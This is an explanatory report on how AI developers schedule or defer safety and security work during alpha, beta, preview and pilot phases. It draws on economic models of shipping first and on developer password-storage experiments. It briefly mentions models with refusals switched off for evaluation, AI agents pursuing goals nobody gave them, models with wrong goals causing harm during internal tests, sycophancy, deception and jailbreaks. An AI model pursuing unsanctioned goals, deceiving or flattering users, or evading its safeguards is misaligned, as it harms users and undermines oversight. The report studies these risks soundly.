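# Putting off safety and security work while generative AI products are on trial

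## Trial phases, safety work and what counts as putting it off

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The companies that make it usually try a product on their own staff, invited customers and often the general public, and keep changing it while people use it, rather than finishing it in private before putting it on sale. A trial phase is any period in which people use or test a product or model that its maker does not yet treat as finished. Google says that "alpha" and "beta" tests of its cloud products typically last about six months each, so a product that goes through both is on trial for about a year.

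Developers also have to protect the people affected by such a product by writing filters, testing for dangerous behaviour and securing databases. They can do this work before, during or after a trial. Whether AI companies leave too much of it until the end is a factual question, but answering it requires first defining "too much" and "the end", and the companies' own labels are little help with either.

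### The phases, and who can come to harm in each

Companies name their trial phases differently, skip some and run others at the same time. Generally, though, more people get access to a product with each phase.

Internal testing usually comes first. Only the maker's employees and contractors use the system at this stage, but they may use it for real work as well as testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes development, when engineers are still building a tool, from internal deployment, when the tool already does useful work but only for the organisation that made it. Such a system may read private code or launch training runs for other models. Companies often run it with fewer restrictions than the public version because its users are employees rather than anonymous customers. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model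 Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, frontier companies, which have the most advanced models, use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can harm people outside the company before it is released. A thief could copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an employee could misuse it, or an AI agent (a model that acts on its own) could pursue a goal nobody gave it. The paper therefore argues that testing just before release suits cars and toys, where the danger falls mainly on the buyer, better than it suits powerful models. *Open Problems in Frontier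 AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that outsiders also know much less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they release products.

In a limited preview, outsiders join by invitation, often under a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft lets customers use its early access previews only for internal evaluation and bars them from using the previews in production, meaning for real work with real users. The people exposed are the invited customers and anyone whose data they enter. Microsoft (2025) warns in its data protection addendum that previews "may employ lesser or different privacy and security measures" than finished products, and tells customers to keep personal data out unless it has noted otherwise. Microsoft has also used this wording outside AI, for a preview of confidential virtual machines, which are rented computers with extra protection for data.

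An experimental public release is open to anyone but labeled as not final. *Experimental models*, an earlier Google guide for developers, described the company's experimental Gemini models as not for production use and, a few lines later, as "available for all users". The experimental label later figured in a dispute over missing safety documents. Google now says experimental models are typically unsuitable for production, but it allows production use of models it labels "preview". For cloud customers, Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restricts previews to evaluation and testing, then lifts the restriction on one Google platform for a long list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A business may therefore be using a "preview" to serve paying customers. The people exposed at this stage include some who never chose to take part, such as a man whom a chatbot falsely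 describes as having committed a crime.

An A/B test gives some users a new version and leaves others on the old one, so that the company can compare the two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks before a launch: automated tests, hands-on trials by in-house experts, safety evaluations and, for frontier models or risky new features, deliberate attempts to break the system. OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users only after its safety checks. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even one per cent would be five million people, though OpenAI did not give the actual share. People in an A/B test typically see no "beta" label and assume they have the ordinary product. OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase that users opt into.

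In a customer pilot, one client's staff use the product in their business, often with real records. Customers who join Google's programme for unreleased products accept that Google's data-location and access-transparency requirements will not apply to the test data. The people in those records have usually not agreed to take part. For example, when a hospital pilots a note-taking assistant, its patients are part of the trial even if they don't know about it.

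General availability is the point at which a company declares the product finished and supports it for all customers. More people are exposed than in earlier phases, but the company's full protections should also be in force, which makes general availability the natural standard for judging those phases. Trials can continue after this point. OpenAI ran A/B tests on new versions of the model behind ChatGPT while hundreds of millions of people were routinely using the product.

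### Safety work and security work

Safety work aims to stop a system from causing harm through its own behaviour or through misuse. It includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave, and building filters that block requests for things like instructions for making a poison. It also includes writing a model card or system card, the public document in which a developer describes a model's tests, limits and risks. Security work protects the system, its data and its surroundings from intrusion and leaks. Examples in Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* include giving a training job access only to the data it needs, and capping the number of queries a user can send so that nobody can work out a model's weights from its answers.

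In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) instead distinguish the two by intent, assigning accidents to safety and attacks to security. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, catches accidental garbling, but a forger can compute a new one, so protecting against forgery requires a secret key. Their definitions make a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) a security problem, though they acknowledge that many people use "safety" more broadly and include misuse. The broader usage is more practical for product launches because it matches what companies do under that name. For example, the safety evaluations with which OpenAI could block a launch in 2025 mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

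Having done safety work is poor evidence of having done security work, and vice versa. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) finds that measures that reduce accidental harm can still fail against a determined attacker.

A safeguard is a measure in force on a running system, such as a filter, a monitor or an access limit. Red teaming is not a safeguard, because the system doesn't change until someone fixes what the testers found. In workplace studies, "responsible AI work" covers fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and related tasks. Developers commonly report doing such work. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in October 2024 that developers described using benchmark tests, red teaming, monitoring after launch and reviews by mixed teams of specialists. Those reviews could delay a launch, but one expert told GAO that a developer may not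 put all of its models through them. GAO did not check how well any of these practices worked.

### Who the developers are

Laboratories that train models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, choose the training data, teach the models what to refuse and secure the weights.

Many more companies build products on a model that someone else trained. They inherit the model's refusals and any gaps in them, but they still have to decide, for example, which database the chatbot may read and which actions need a person's approval. The work can be divided the same way within a single company because, as Google notes, one team typically trains the model and another builds the application. Each side may then assume that the other has put the protections in place. Microsoft warns that some preview models may be more likely to produce harmful content or easier to jailbreak, and it explicitly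 makes the customer responsible for adding suitable measures.

Most start-ups are among these builders, but they have less money and often nobody working full-time on security. Many have few or no separate phases and give their first working version to their first customer.

Some firms in other industries also make tools for their own use, such as an insurer whose staff build an assistant for handling claims. Because the firm doesn't sell the tool, it never has to declare it finished. The "pilot" can run for years on real records without reaching anything like general availability.

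### When is a task late?

Deferral means postponing a safety or security task until after the phase in which the risk first arises. Different risks begin at different times, so whether a task has been deferred depends on when its risk begins rather than on the launch date.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. METR observes that this risk is unusually hard to end, because a company can stop misuse of a public service by switching it off, but a model it no longer uses can still be stolen. The weights therefore need protection during training. In METR's view, tests for dangerous abilities are due before wide internal use at the latest. A filter against abusive customers is due when there are customers. A company that builds the filter the week before its first invited users arrive has put nothing off, even if its staff have been running the model for months. It has sequenced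 the work sensibly, since the risk of customer abuse had not yet arisen.

In *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), a study of early adopters, thirteen participants thought AI-written code was secure enough for their purposes, mainly because they were not using it in production or for anything critical. That is a good reason until someone copies the code into a live product. Nothing in the code marks that change, so security work planned for a later stage can end up being put off without anyone deciding to do so.

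Promises to test "before deployment" can hide the same slippage. In most of the cases covered in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included a company's own internal use. Two people can therefore read the same promise and expect the testing to be done by dates months apart. A release gate, which is a rule that a product may not enter its next phase until it passes a named check, avoids this ambiguity only if it names the phase.

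Even when waiting is defensible, it can also make a safeguard harder to add. The work needed to add one to a finished product varies enormously. A developer can put a filter around a finished model without changing the model, but removing a hidden backdoor from a model's code may mean training the whole model again, according to Google. Google also advises companies to bring security, privacy and risk staff onto the team from the start, so that they don't raise their concerns after the fact. If this is advice about planning, a team can follow it and still build safeguards in stages, for example by designing a login on day one and building it in month three.

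Deprioritisation is giving safety or security work less time, money or authority than competing work, whether or not anyone does it later. It often accompanies deferral but can happen without it. If a company gives two testers three days to examine a product that forty engineers spent a year on, and they finish before launch, it has deprioritised the work without deferring it. A lack of authority is easy to overlook. In 2025, OpenAI was already running evaluations for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch directly. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

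### Three questions, tried on three cases

The evidence on deferral ranges from laboratory experiments to contract clauses, and three questions can be put to every piece of it:

- Weakness: was the protection weaker than in a later phase?
- Choice: did someone choose that?
- Exposure: was anyone exposed meanwhile?

A trial version's safeguards need to be checked for weakness one at a time. Google sets tighter rate limits on its experimental models, so a trial version may be better protected than the finished product on that measure, whatever the state of its other safeguards. If a company puts off a filter and then never builds it, there is no stronger later phase to compare with, so the fair comparison is with what the company planned or promised.

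Putting work off is a choice, so a flaw that nobody knew about is not a deferred task, though it may be a sign of deprioritisation if nobody had time to look for it. Proof of the choice is usually in a company's internal schedules and budgets. Microsoft's clause on previews is rare public evidence, but it proves only that the company kept open the option of weaker protections, not that any particular preview had them.

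Exposure means that someone could have been harmed, whether or not anyone was. When there is weakness and choice but no exposure, the likely explanation is sequencing.

A bank's software team might build a demo assistant that answers questions about account balances and show it to managers on one laptop, with two hundred made-up customers, no login and no filter. The team has chosen weaker protection than the assistant will have later, but it has deferred nothing, because there is nobody to expose. That could change if the program contains a working key to the bank's account with a model provider, since the key is a real secret even if the customers are fictional. It could also change if the managers like the demo and someone loads real records the following Monday. The missing login is then overdue, even though the program is the same.

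If a chatbot labelled "beta" has a million users who each have one conversation a day, and one conversation in ten thousand goes badly wrong, there are a hundred bad conversations a day. The label does not change that number. It also does not prove that the company deferred safety work, because the company may have run every check it would run for a finished product and kept the word "beta" because some features are missing. An investigator needs to know what changed on the day the label came off. If the company added a new filter and did its first round of red teaming then, it had deferred both.

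The hardest case is a model whose refusals the developer has switched off to measure its abilities. A model that refuses to attack a practice server will score badly on a hacking test whether or not it could have carried out the attack. Evaluators therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The developer has deliberately weakened a protection, but as part of safety work. It then has to limit the model's exposure by isolating the test machines, restricting access to a short list of people and guarding the weights. Nobody outside needs the refusals yet while those protections are in place, but a developer without them has deferred security work, and incidents during internal tests in 2026 showed that the danger is real. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that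 a capable model with the wrong goals "will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

The measurement argument also justifies leaving refusals off only while a model is being used for measurement. Kwon and Casper write that frontier companies often use helpful-only models for research and development because unrestricted models are more valuable there. If an engineer uses one all day for ordinary work, the company needs another reason for leaving refusals off.

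## Economic theory: when it pays a company to ship first and protect later

Software companies sold unfinished products long before generative AI, and by the 2000s researchers had worked out some of the reasons. Their papers deal with ordinary bugs and security holes, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI products on trial.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure software at least as much on bad incentives as on bad engineering. He pointed to three features of the software business. A program is worth more to each user when more people use it, the first copy may cost millions to make while later copies cost very little, and customers find it expensive to switch programs. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so getting in early matters a great deal. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude,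 then associated with Microsoft, as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational in many such markets.

Security also hindered vendors more directly. A new platform needs outside developers to write programs for it. Strict access controls make their work harder, so a vendor could attract developers by leaving the controls out.

Generative AI fits this description only partly. Training a model costs far more than answering one more question, and companies that sell access to models want outside developers to build on them. But a business can often replace one model with another fairly easily, which weakens the case for putting speed to market above all else.

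Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) formally model a related idea in *Sell First, Fix Later*. A software vendor chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Waiting removes bugs but delays sales. A patch, like the program itself, costs about the same to produce whether ten people install it or ten million, whereas a carmaker that discovers a faulty brake has to repair every car. The software vendor therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later, when the market is larger. At comparable costs, a software monopolist ships with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but also invests more in support after the sale.

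Arora and colleagues found that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is likely because users gain from having the program sooner, but the vendor collects only part of that gain. The 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds a second vendor and finds that the one with the more valuable product enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the vendor also spends more on patching.

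Early release can even help a company find its bugs. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models a company whose own testers look for bugs before release and whose users report them afterwards, at a rate that grows with the number of users. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. In the model, the company also loses goodwill over each remaining bug in proportion to the number of users, so a bug found while there are few users does little damage.

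That is a good argument for small trials. It also justifies adding some safeguards only after a trial has begun, because a company can't filter abuse that nobody has thought of. But it works better for accidents than for misuse, because customers want crashes fixed but may prefer to keep quiet if they find a way around a filter.

### A small model of deferral

Suppose a company has a product that is ready for a trial except that it lacks one safeguard, such as a filter or a proper login system. The company can build the safeguard first and start the trial late, or start now and add the safeguard afterwards if the product proves worth keeping.

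Protecting first costs **c + gT**, the price of the safeguard plus the revenue lost while the company builds it. Deferring costs **p·c·(1 + r) + L·h·H**, the expected price of adding the safeguard later plus the expected harm the company must pay for. The company defers when deferring costs less. The values below are invented.

| Letter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c | cost of the safeguard if built first | $1m |
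| g | revenue lost per week of delay | $0.2m |
| T | weeks of delay | 4 |
| p | chance that the product survives its trial | 0.3 |
| r | extra cost of retrofitting, as a share of c | 0.5 |
| h | chance of harm during the trial | 0.05 |
| H | size of that harm | $50m |
| L | share of the harm that the company pays for | 0.1 |

With these numbers, protecting first costs $1m plus four weeks at $0.2m a week, or $1.8m in total. Deferring costs $0.45m for the possible retrofit and $0.25m for the company's share of the expected harm, or $0.7m in total. The company therefore defers and saves $1.1m on average.

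Most of the saving is unrelated to harm. The company avoids $0.8m in lost revenue, and it spends less on safeguards because seven products in ten never reach the stage where one would be added. Retrofitting a safeguard costs 50% more than building it at the start, but the company expects to do it for only three products in ten. For retrofit costs alone to change the decision, adding the safeguard later would have to cost more than five times as much as building it first. That can happen when the fix requires retraining a model, but is unlikely when it only requires putting a filter around one.

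A trial differs from an ordinary launch in that the company does not know whether the product will survive. If it knew the product would survive, deferring safety and security work would cost $1.75m and would barely be worth doing.

Setting L to 1 counts all the harm, whoever suffers it. Deferring then costs $2.95m, and protecting first is clearly better. The two options cost the same when L is 0.54, so in this example a company that pays for less than about half of the harm will defer.

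The same gap shows up in the risks a company would accept. A company that pays for all the harm defers only when the chance of harm is below 2.7 per cent, while one that pays for a tenth of it defers whenever the chance is below 27 per cent. Between those two figures, deferral benefits the company that pays for a tenth but is a net loss to society.

When the chance of harm is below 2.7 per cent, deferring the safeguard is good for both. Suppose the chance is 0.5 per cent, perhaps because the trial has only a few users and no real records, and the company pays for all the harm. Deferring still costs $0.70m. Requiring the safeguard first would waste $1.1m on average, mostly on delay and on protecting products that would be dropped anyway. In the model, this is sensible sequencing, though the trial still carries a small risk.

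For simplicity, these comparisons treat the company's lost revenue as a loss to society. This could overstate the loss, since customers who can't buy the product for four weeks may spend the money on something just as useful. It could also understate it if the product is worth much more to them than its price.

It is generous to assume, as the model does, that the company will add the safeguard if the product survives. At that point the retrofit costs $1.5m, while another unprotected period as long as the trial costs the company only $0.25m in expected harm. If nothing else changed, the retrofit would take six such periods to pay for itself. More users would normally mean more harm, which strengthens the case for acting, but a company that planned in good faith to add protection later can still find it cheaper to wait.

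### When somebody else pays for the harm

A negative externality is harm that falls on people outside a transaction. In the model it appears as a low L. Anderson described an example from banking. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

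AI products can harm people who have no dealings with the company at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose likeness appears in fake intimate images. Customers can at least respond to a dangerous product by paying less for it or leaving. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes from a review of economic theory that this market pressure does much of the work of protecting customers but little for third parties. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the subject.)

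A company's wealth also limits how much harm it can pay for. Suppose the company in the example has $20m and would lose all of it in a disaster. Its expected loss is then at most 5 per cent of $20m, or $1m, whether the victims lose $50m or $5bn. With the possible retrofit, deferring costs at most $1.45m, less than the $1.8m for protecting first, so the company would defer however large the harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Trout reports strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental damage.

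However, the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If its assets and prospects are together worth more than $27m, they have enough to lose that the company will protect first. A promising start-up could easily be worth that much to its founders. But founders may be more afraid of running out of money than of causing an accident, and spending on safeguards makes running out more likely. In a model that Trout describes, companies threatened mainly by running out of money take even less care than would be expected from their limited assets alone. Trout also cites studies in which companies with thin profit margins had less safe products or more injuries at work.

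Liability law and insurance are ways to raise L, which in the deferral model makes companies wait longer before release. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) found the opposite in a model that compares vendors who host software for their customers with vendors whose customers run it themselves. Hosting vendors bear more of the cost of defects, but they maximize profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them.

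Hosting also changes other things, including the vendor's profits, so the result doesn't mean that making a given company pay more would speed up its releases. But most chatbots are hosted, so the result is a reason not to assume that a company will be slow and careful just because it has to deal with its own failures.

### What rivals add

A rival can make delay more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company holding back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose each week of delay now costs the company $0.5m because customers sign up elsewhere. Protecting first would cost $3m, and deferring would cost $2.95m even if the company paid for all the harm, so it would defer.

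Losing revenue to a rival is a different problem from harm the company doesn't pay for, and making the company pay for that harm doesn't solve it. If the company protects first, much of the extra revenue it loses goes to the rival and isn't lost to society, so society would still be better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the motive for racing to build advanced AI into impatience, danger that a company doesn't pay for, and the contest for position.

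*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

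A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The temptation to do this depends on the team's "enmity" (e), or how much it minds losing. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, the two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

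With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Each team still suffers the full harm of a disaster in this model, but a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project more dangerous.

As an exception to this result, adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. The model is also far from a normal product launch, where there is no single finish line and a company that comes second can still do good business.

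In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accepted that competition could produce a race to the bottom but asked when companies would have reason to avoid one. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which each company gains by cutting safety if the others don't cut theirs, but all end up worse off if every company does.

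Suppose, as an invented example, that two companies earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and its careless rival earns 12. Each company does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both end up with 4. Now suppose that customers or courts punish a company that is careless when its rival is careful, so that it earns 8 instead of 12. Each company then does better by being careful whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too.

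Askell and colleagues identified five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trust that the others will cooperate, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain from taking advantage of careful rivals, and a larger loss when everyone is careless. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else. Drug companies also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

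They also doubted how much being first is worth, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about what customers want. Their analysis was deliberately pessimistic. It assumed that the first company gets at least a moderate advantage and, for the most part, that companies care only about profit.

A newer model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies react to each other over time. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading company's AI capabilities get ahead of safety, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. When the risk is high, the companies hold back out of self-interest. When it is low, they race. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

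Shared danger therefore does little to prevent most of the harms that a trial is likely to cause. A leaked customer database harms the customers and embarrasses the company, but it won't put the whole industry out of business.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new abilities until they release a product, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Long internal trials create this kind of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's abilities. In their model each team makes only one decision, so a team can learn that the race is close but can't use later information to keep a truce. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can respond to each other, which is more realistic for companies that release several models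 a year. But they also assume that a hidden model is harmless until release, which METR, for one, disputes.

### Where the assumptions can fail

A company can lose much more from damage to its reputation than it pays to victims. In the original example, it would protect first if harm during the trial would also cost it more than $22m in lost business. A loss that large is plausible for a large company with a valuable name, but much less so for an unknown start-up. According to theoretical work reviewed by Trout, reputation restrains companies less as competition increases. An "experimental" label may weaken this restraint further if the public is more forgiving of labelled products, though none of these models includes labels.

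The example assumes that an unprotected product sells as well as a protected one. If customers wanted security and would pay only half price for an unprotected product during a twelve-week trial, the company would lose another $1.2m by deferring protection, and protecting first would become slightly cheaper than deferring.

But customers can only demand protection they can recognise. Anderson borrowed an argument from the economics of used cars. In the example, half the cars for sale are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends heavily on protection is in the same position as the owner of a good car if customers can't tell its product from an unprotected one. Large corporate clients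 with their own security staff can inspect a product before they buy it, so a company has more reason to protect a pilot at a bank than a free chatbot.

The model counts a safeguard purely as a cost, but some safeguards also improve the product. A system that gives fewer false answers is both safer and more useful. The company in the example would build any safeguard before launch if it added more than $1.1m in value, so competition can sometimes improve safety.

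Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled several businesses that build on one AI provider's model, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money, so an agency that prevents them has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because the agencies receive part of the benefit of its safety work.

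Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. The companies in his model choose how much to spend on safety but not when to release, so his result is more about giving safety a low priority than about postponing it. Even so, it shows that competition reduces safety only in some cases, depending on whether a company that takes more care earns more by doing so.

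The argument for shipping first depends on being able to fix problems later, but some harm can't be repaired. A patch can close the hole through which records leaked, but it can't undo the disclosure. Dropping a failed product normally saves the company the cost of a retrofit and ends the danger, but if a thief has copied the model's weights, the danger continues.

Irreparable harm also makes it harder to learn from experience. Askell and colleagues point out that customers could judge AI systems by their record of failures, but this leaves everyone exposed to the first serious failure. A low probability of such harm is a weaker excuse for deferring protection than a low probability of an ordinary bug, especially when the probability is the company's own guess. A team that honestly believes the chance of harm is 0.5 per cent when it is really 5 per cent will think deferral is right for everybody.

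The largest assumption may be that companies calculate whether deferral pays at all. Askell and colleagues note that a company can underinvest in safety unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences. They also note that people who work at AI companies care about more than profit, so a company may protect first even when deferring would be cheaper. The models establish a motive for deferral, which should be strongest when a product will probably fail, delay is costly and victims can't make the company pay. They don't establish that AI companies act on that motive, which would take evidence about what developers do when they believe they are building something temporary.

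## Controlled experiments: do developers protect what they think is a prototype?

The most direct test would be to give similar developers the same task, tell half of them that it is only a prototype, and compare the protections they build. Only two of the 161 workplace studies of responsible AI covered by *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) used controlled experiments. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues at the University of Bonn spent several years studying how developers store passwords.

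A website should not store passwords in readable form, because anyone who steals the database then has all of them. The usual protection is hashing, which runs each password through a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The developer should also add a random string, called a salt, so that two users with the same password get different results, and use a slow function so that a thief can't try billions of guesses. Some programming frameworks include code that does all of this. A developer who leaves it out has usually skipped a well-known step that takes little effort.

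### Students in a laboratory

For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues paid 20 computer science students €100 each to spend up to a working day on the sign-up function of an imaginary university social network. They asked half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy some Java tools were to use. Half of each group worked with Spring, a framework with built-in code for storing passwords, and the rest had to write that code themselves or find a library.

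None of the ten students who weren't asked for security protected the passwords at all. Of the ten who were asked, seven hashed them, and four of those met the researchers' standard for good practice.

Ignorance explains only part of this. All five students who used Spring and weren't asked for security could explain hashing well, but stored the passwords as plain text. One student who was asked couldn't explain hashing but scored highly by using Spring's built-in code. Eight of the ten students who weren't asked said afterwards that the task hadn't required security or that they hadn't known it did. In a pilot, some students who weren't asked went back to add secure storage after a survey question mentioned it.

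Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, kept 18 of these students and added 22 more. Of the 20 students who were asked, 12 hashed the passwords. Again, none of the 20 who weren't asked did. The computers also recorded work in progress, which showed that only two of the students who weren't asked had tried hashing, and both gave up and deleted the attempt.

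Eight of the 20 did not know that hashing and salting mattered for stored passwords. Three said getting the program to work was more important to them, and two said security wasn't part of the task. If putting off security work has to be a choice, the first eight did not put it off, because they didn't know it was needed.

The students also had an obvious excuse, since nobody would ever use the site. Of the 28 whose sites left passwords unprotected, 15 said they would have protected them for a real employer. "If it had been a security company I would have thought of something", one explained. Another expected a supervisor to know about such things. If these students were right about themselves, developers protect real products but neglect practice work, and they might treat a trial version as practice.

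### Freelancers who thought the job was real

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested the excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. They posed as a start-up with a website that had just lost its developer, and hired freelancers online to finish the sign-up function of a network for sharing sports photos. They had changed the story after a pilot that used the university version. A freelancer in that pilot stored the passwords as plain text, and had thought the job was a student's coursework.

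In the main study, 43 freelancers delivered working code. The researchers left one out of the statistics because he had suspected that he was in a study. Of the remaining freelancers, four of the 21 who weren't asked for security hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 13 of the 21 who were asked. These counts include hashing with outdated functions or without a salt. Only two of the four and five of the 13 met the standard for good practice.

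So a real client made little difference. Freelancers who weren't asked did slightly better than students who weren't asked, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. The two groups also differed in experience and task, so the comparison is rough.

In a cleaner test, *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the freelancer experiment but told the participants that it was research. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* that telling them had no significant effect on how they stored passwords. They also say that the samples in these programming studies were smaller than they would have liked, so the studies could have missed a modest effect.

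The last group, also in 2020, was made up of company developers. They knew the task was for research and still chose more secure methods than the students or freelancers had. But their behaviour also depended on whether the researchers asked for security. The 2022 summary gives no counts for this group, so it is hard to say how much better they did.

### What it cost to add security later

Eighteen freelancers submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, including three who had been asked for security. The researchers, still posing as the client, then asked whether they could store the passwords securely. This is a small example of adding a safeguard to a finished product, and it took little time. Half of the freelancers needed about three hours or less. One replied "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes.

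The results were often poor, though. The ten-minute fix used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. Of the 18 freelancers, 12 ended up hashing the passwords, and only four followed good practice. The six who didn't hash them used encryption, which anyone with the key can undo, or Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The researchers had decided to accept anything that looked scrambled, as a client who knew little about security might. A company that plans to add protection after a trial may therefore spend very little on it and get something that only looks secure. In this case, the freelancers made the repair only because the client had looked inside the database.

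Higher pay may have helped a little. Eleven of the 22 freelancers who were offered €200 hashed the passwords at the first attempt, against six of the 20 who were offered €100, but the difference could easily be chance. Pay had a clearer effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted it at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. When it didn't, 12 of 18 accepted it at €100. One freelancer who was asked to add protection afterwards wanted another €20. A manager with a fixed budget for a trial could therefore save money by not mentioning security.

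### What carries over to AI product teams

These experiments varied whether anyone asked for security, and none of them called the task a prototype. Asking mattered for students, freelancers and company developers, and it probably matters on AI teams as well. A developer told to have a chatbot demo ready by Friday is in much the same position as the students who were told about Java tools. If the pattern holds, a trial version will have few protections beyond those written into its requirements, and calling it a prototype does harm mainly because security then gets left out of those requirements.

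The results apply best to young start-ups. The fake company in the freelancer study had no developer of its own and nobody checking the code, and some real products begin in much the same way. The results apply much less well to large AI laboratories. The experiments measured what one person handed in after a few hours or days, whereas a laboratory has security staff and reviews, and may change a first draft a great deal before anyone outside sees it. The student who counted on a supervisor might have been right to do so at such a laboratory.

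Lack of knowledge could be a bigger problem in AI than it was here. Developers can copy well-established solutions for password storage from a manual, but there is no equivalent for stopping a chatbot from encouraging a user's delusions. Asking for "safety" may therefore achieve less than asking for secure password storage did, and even that request failed in eight of 20 cases among the students.

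The lack of real users is harder to judge. Nobody could have been harmed in the student laboratory, and it is reasonable to leave protection out of something nobody will use. But the freelancers believed real people would sign up, so that defence doesn't cover them. *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina's dissertation on the whole series, concludes that participants tended to ignore security even in an application meant for real use.

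The experiments also give a reason to distrust what developers say about their own habits. Of the 30 freelancers who said they stored passwords securely without being told to, 14 had just submitted an insecure first version. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) likewise describes developers who stored passwords insecurely but thought they were following best practice.

### Do AI coding tools repeat the pattern?

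Many developers now get a first version of their code from an AI model, so a prototype's security depends partly on what the model produces when nobody mentions security.

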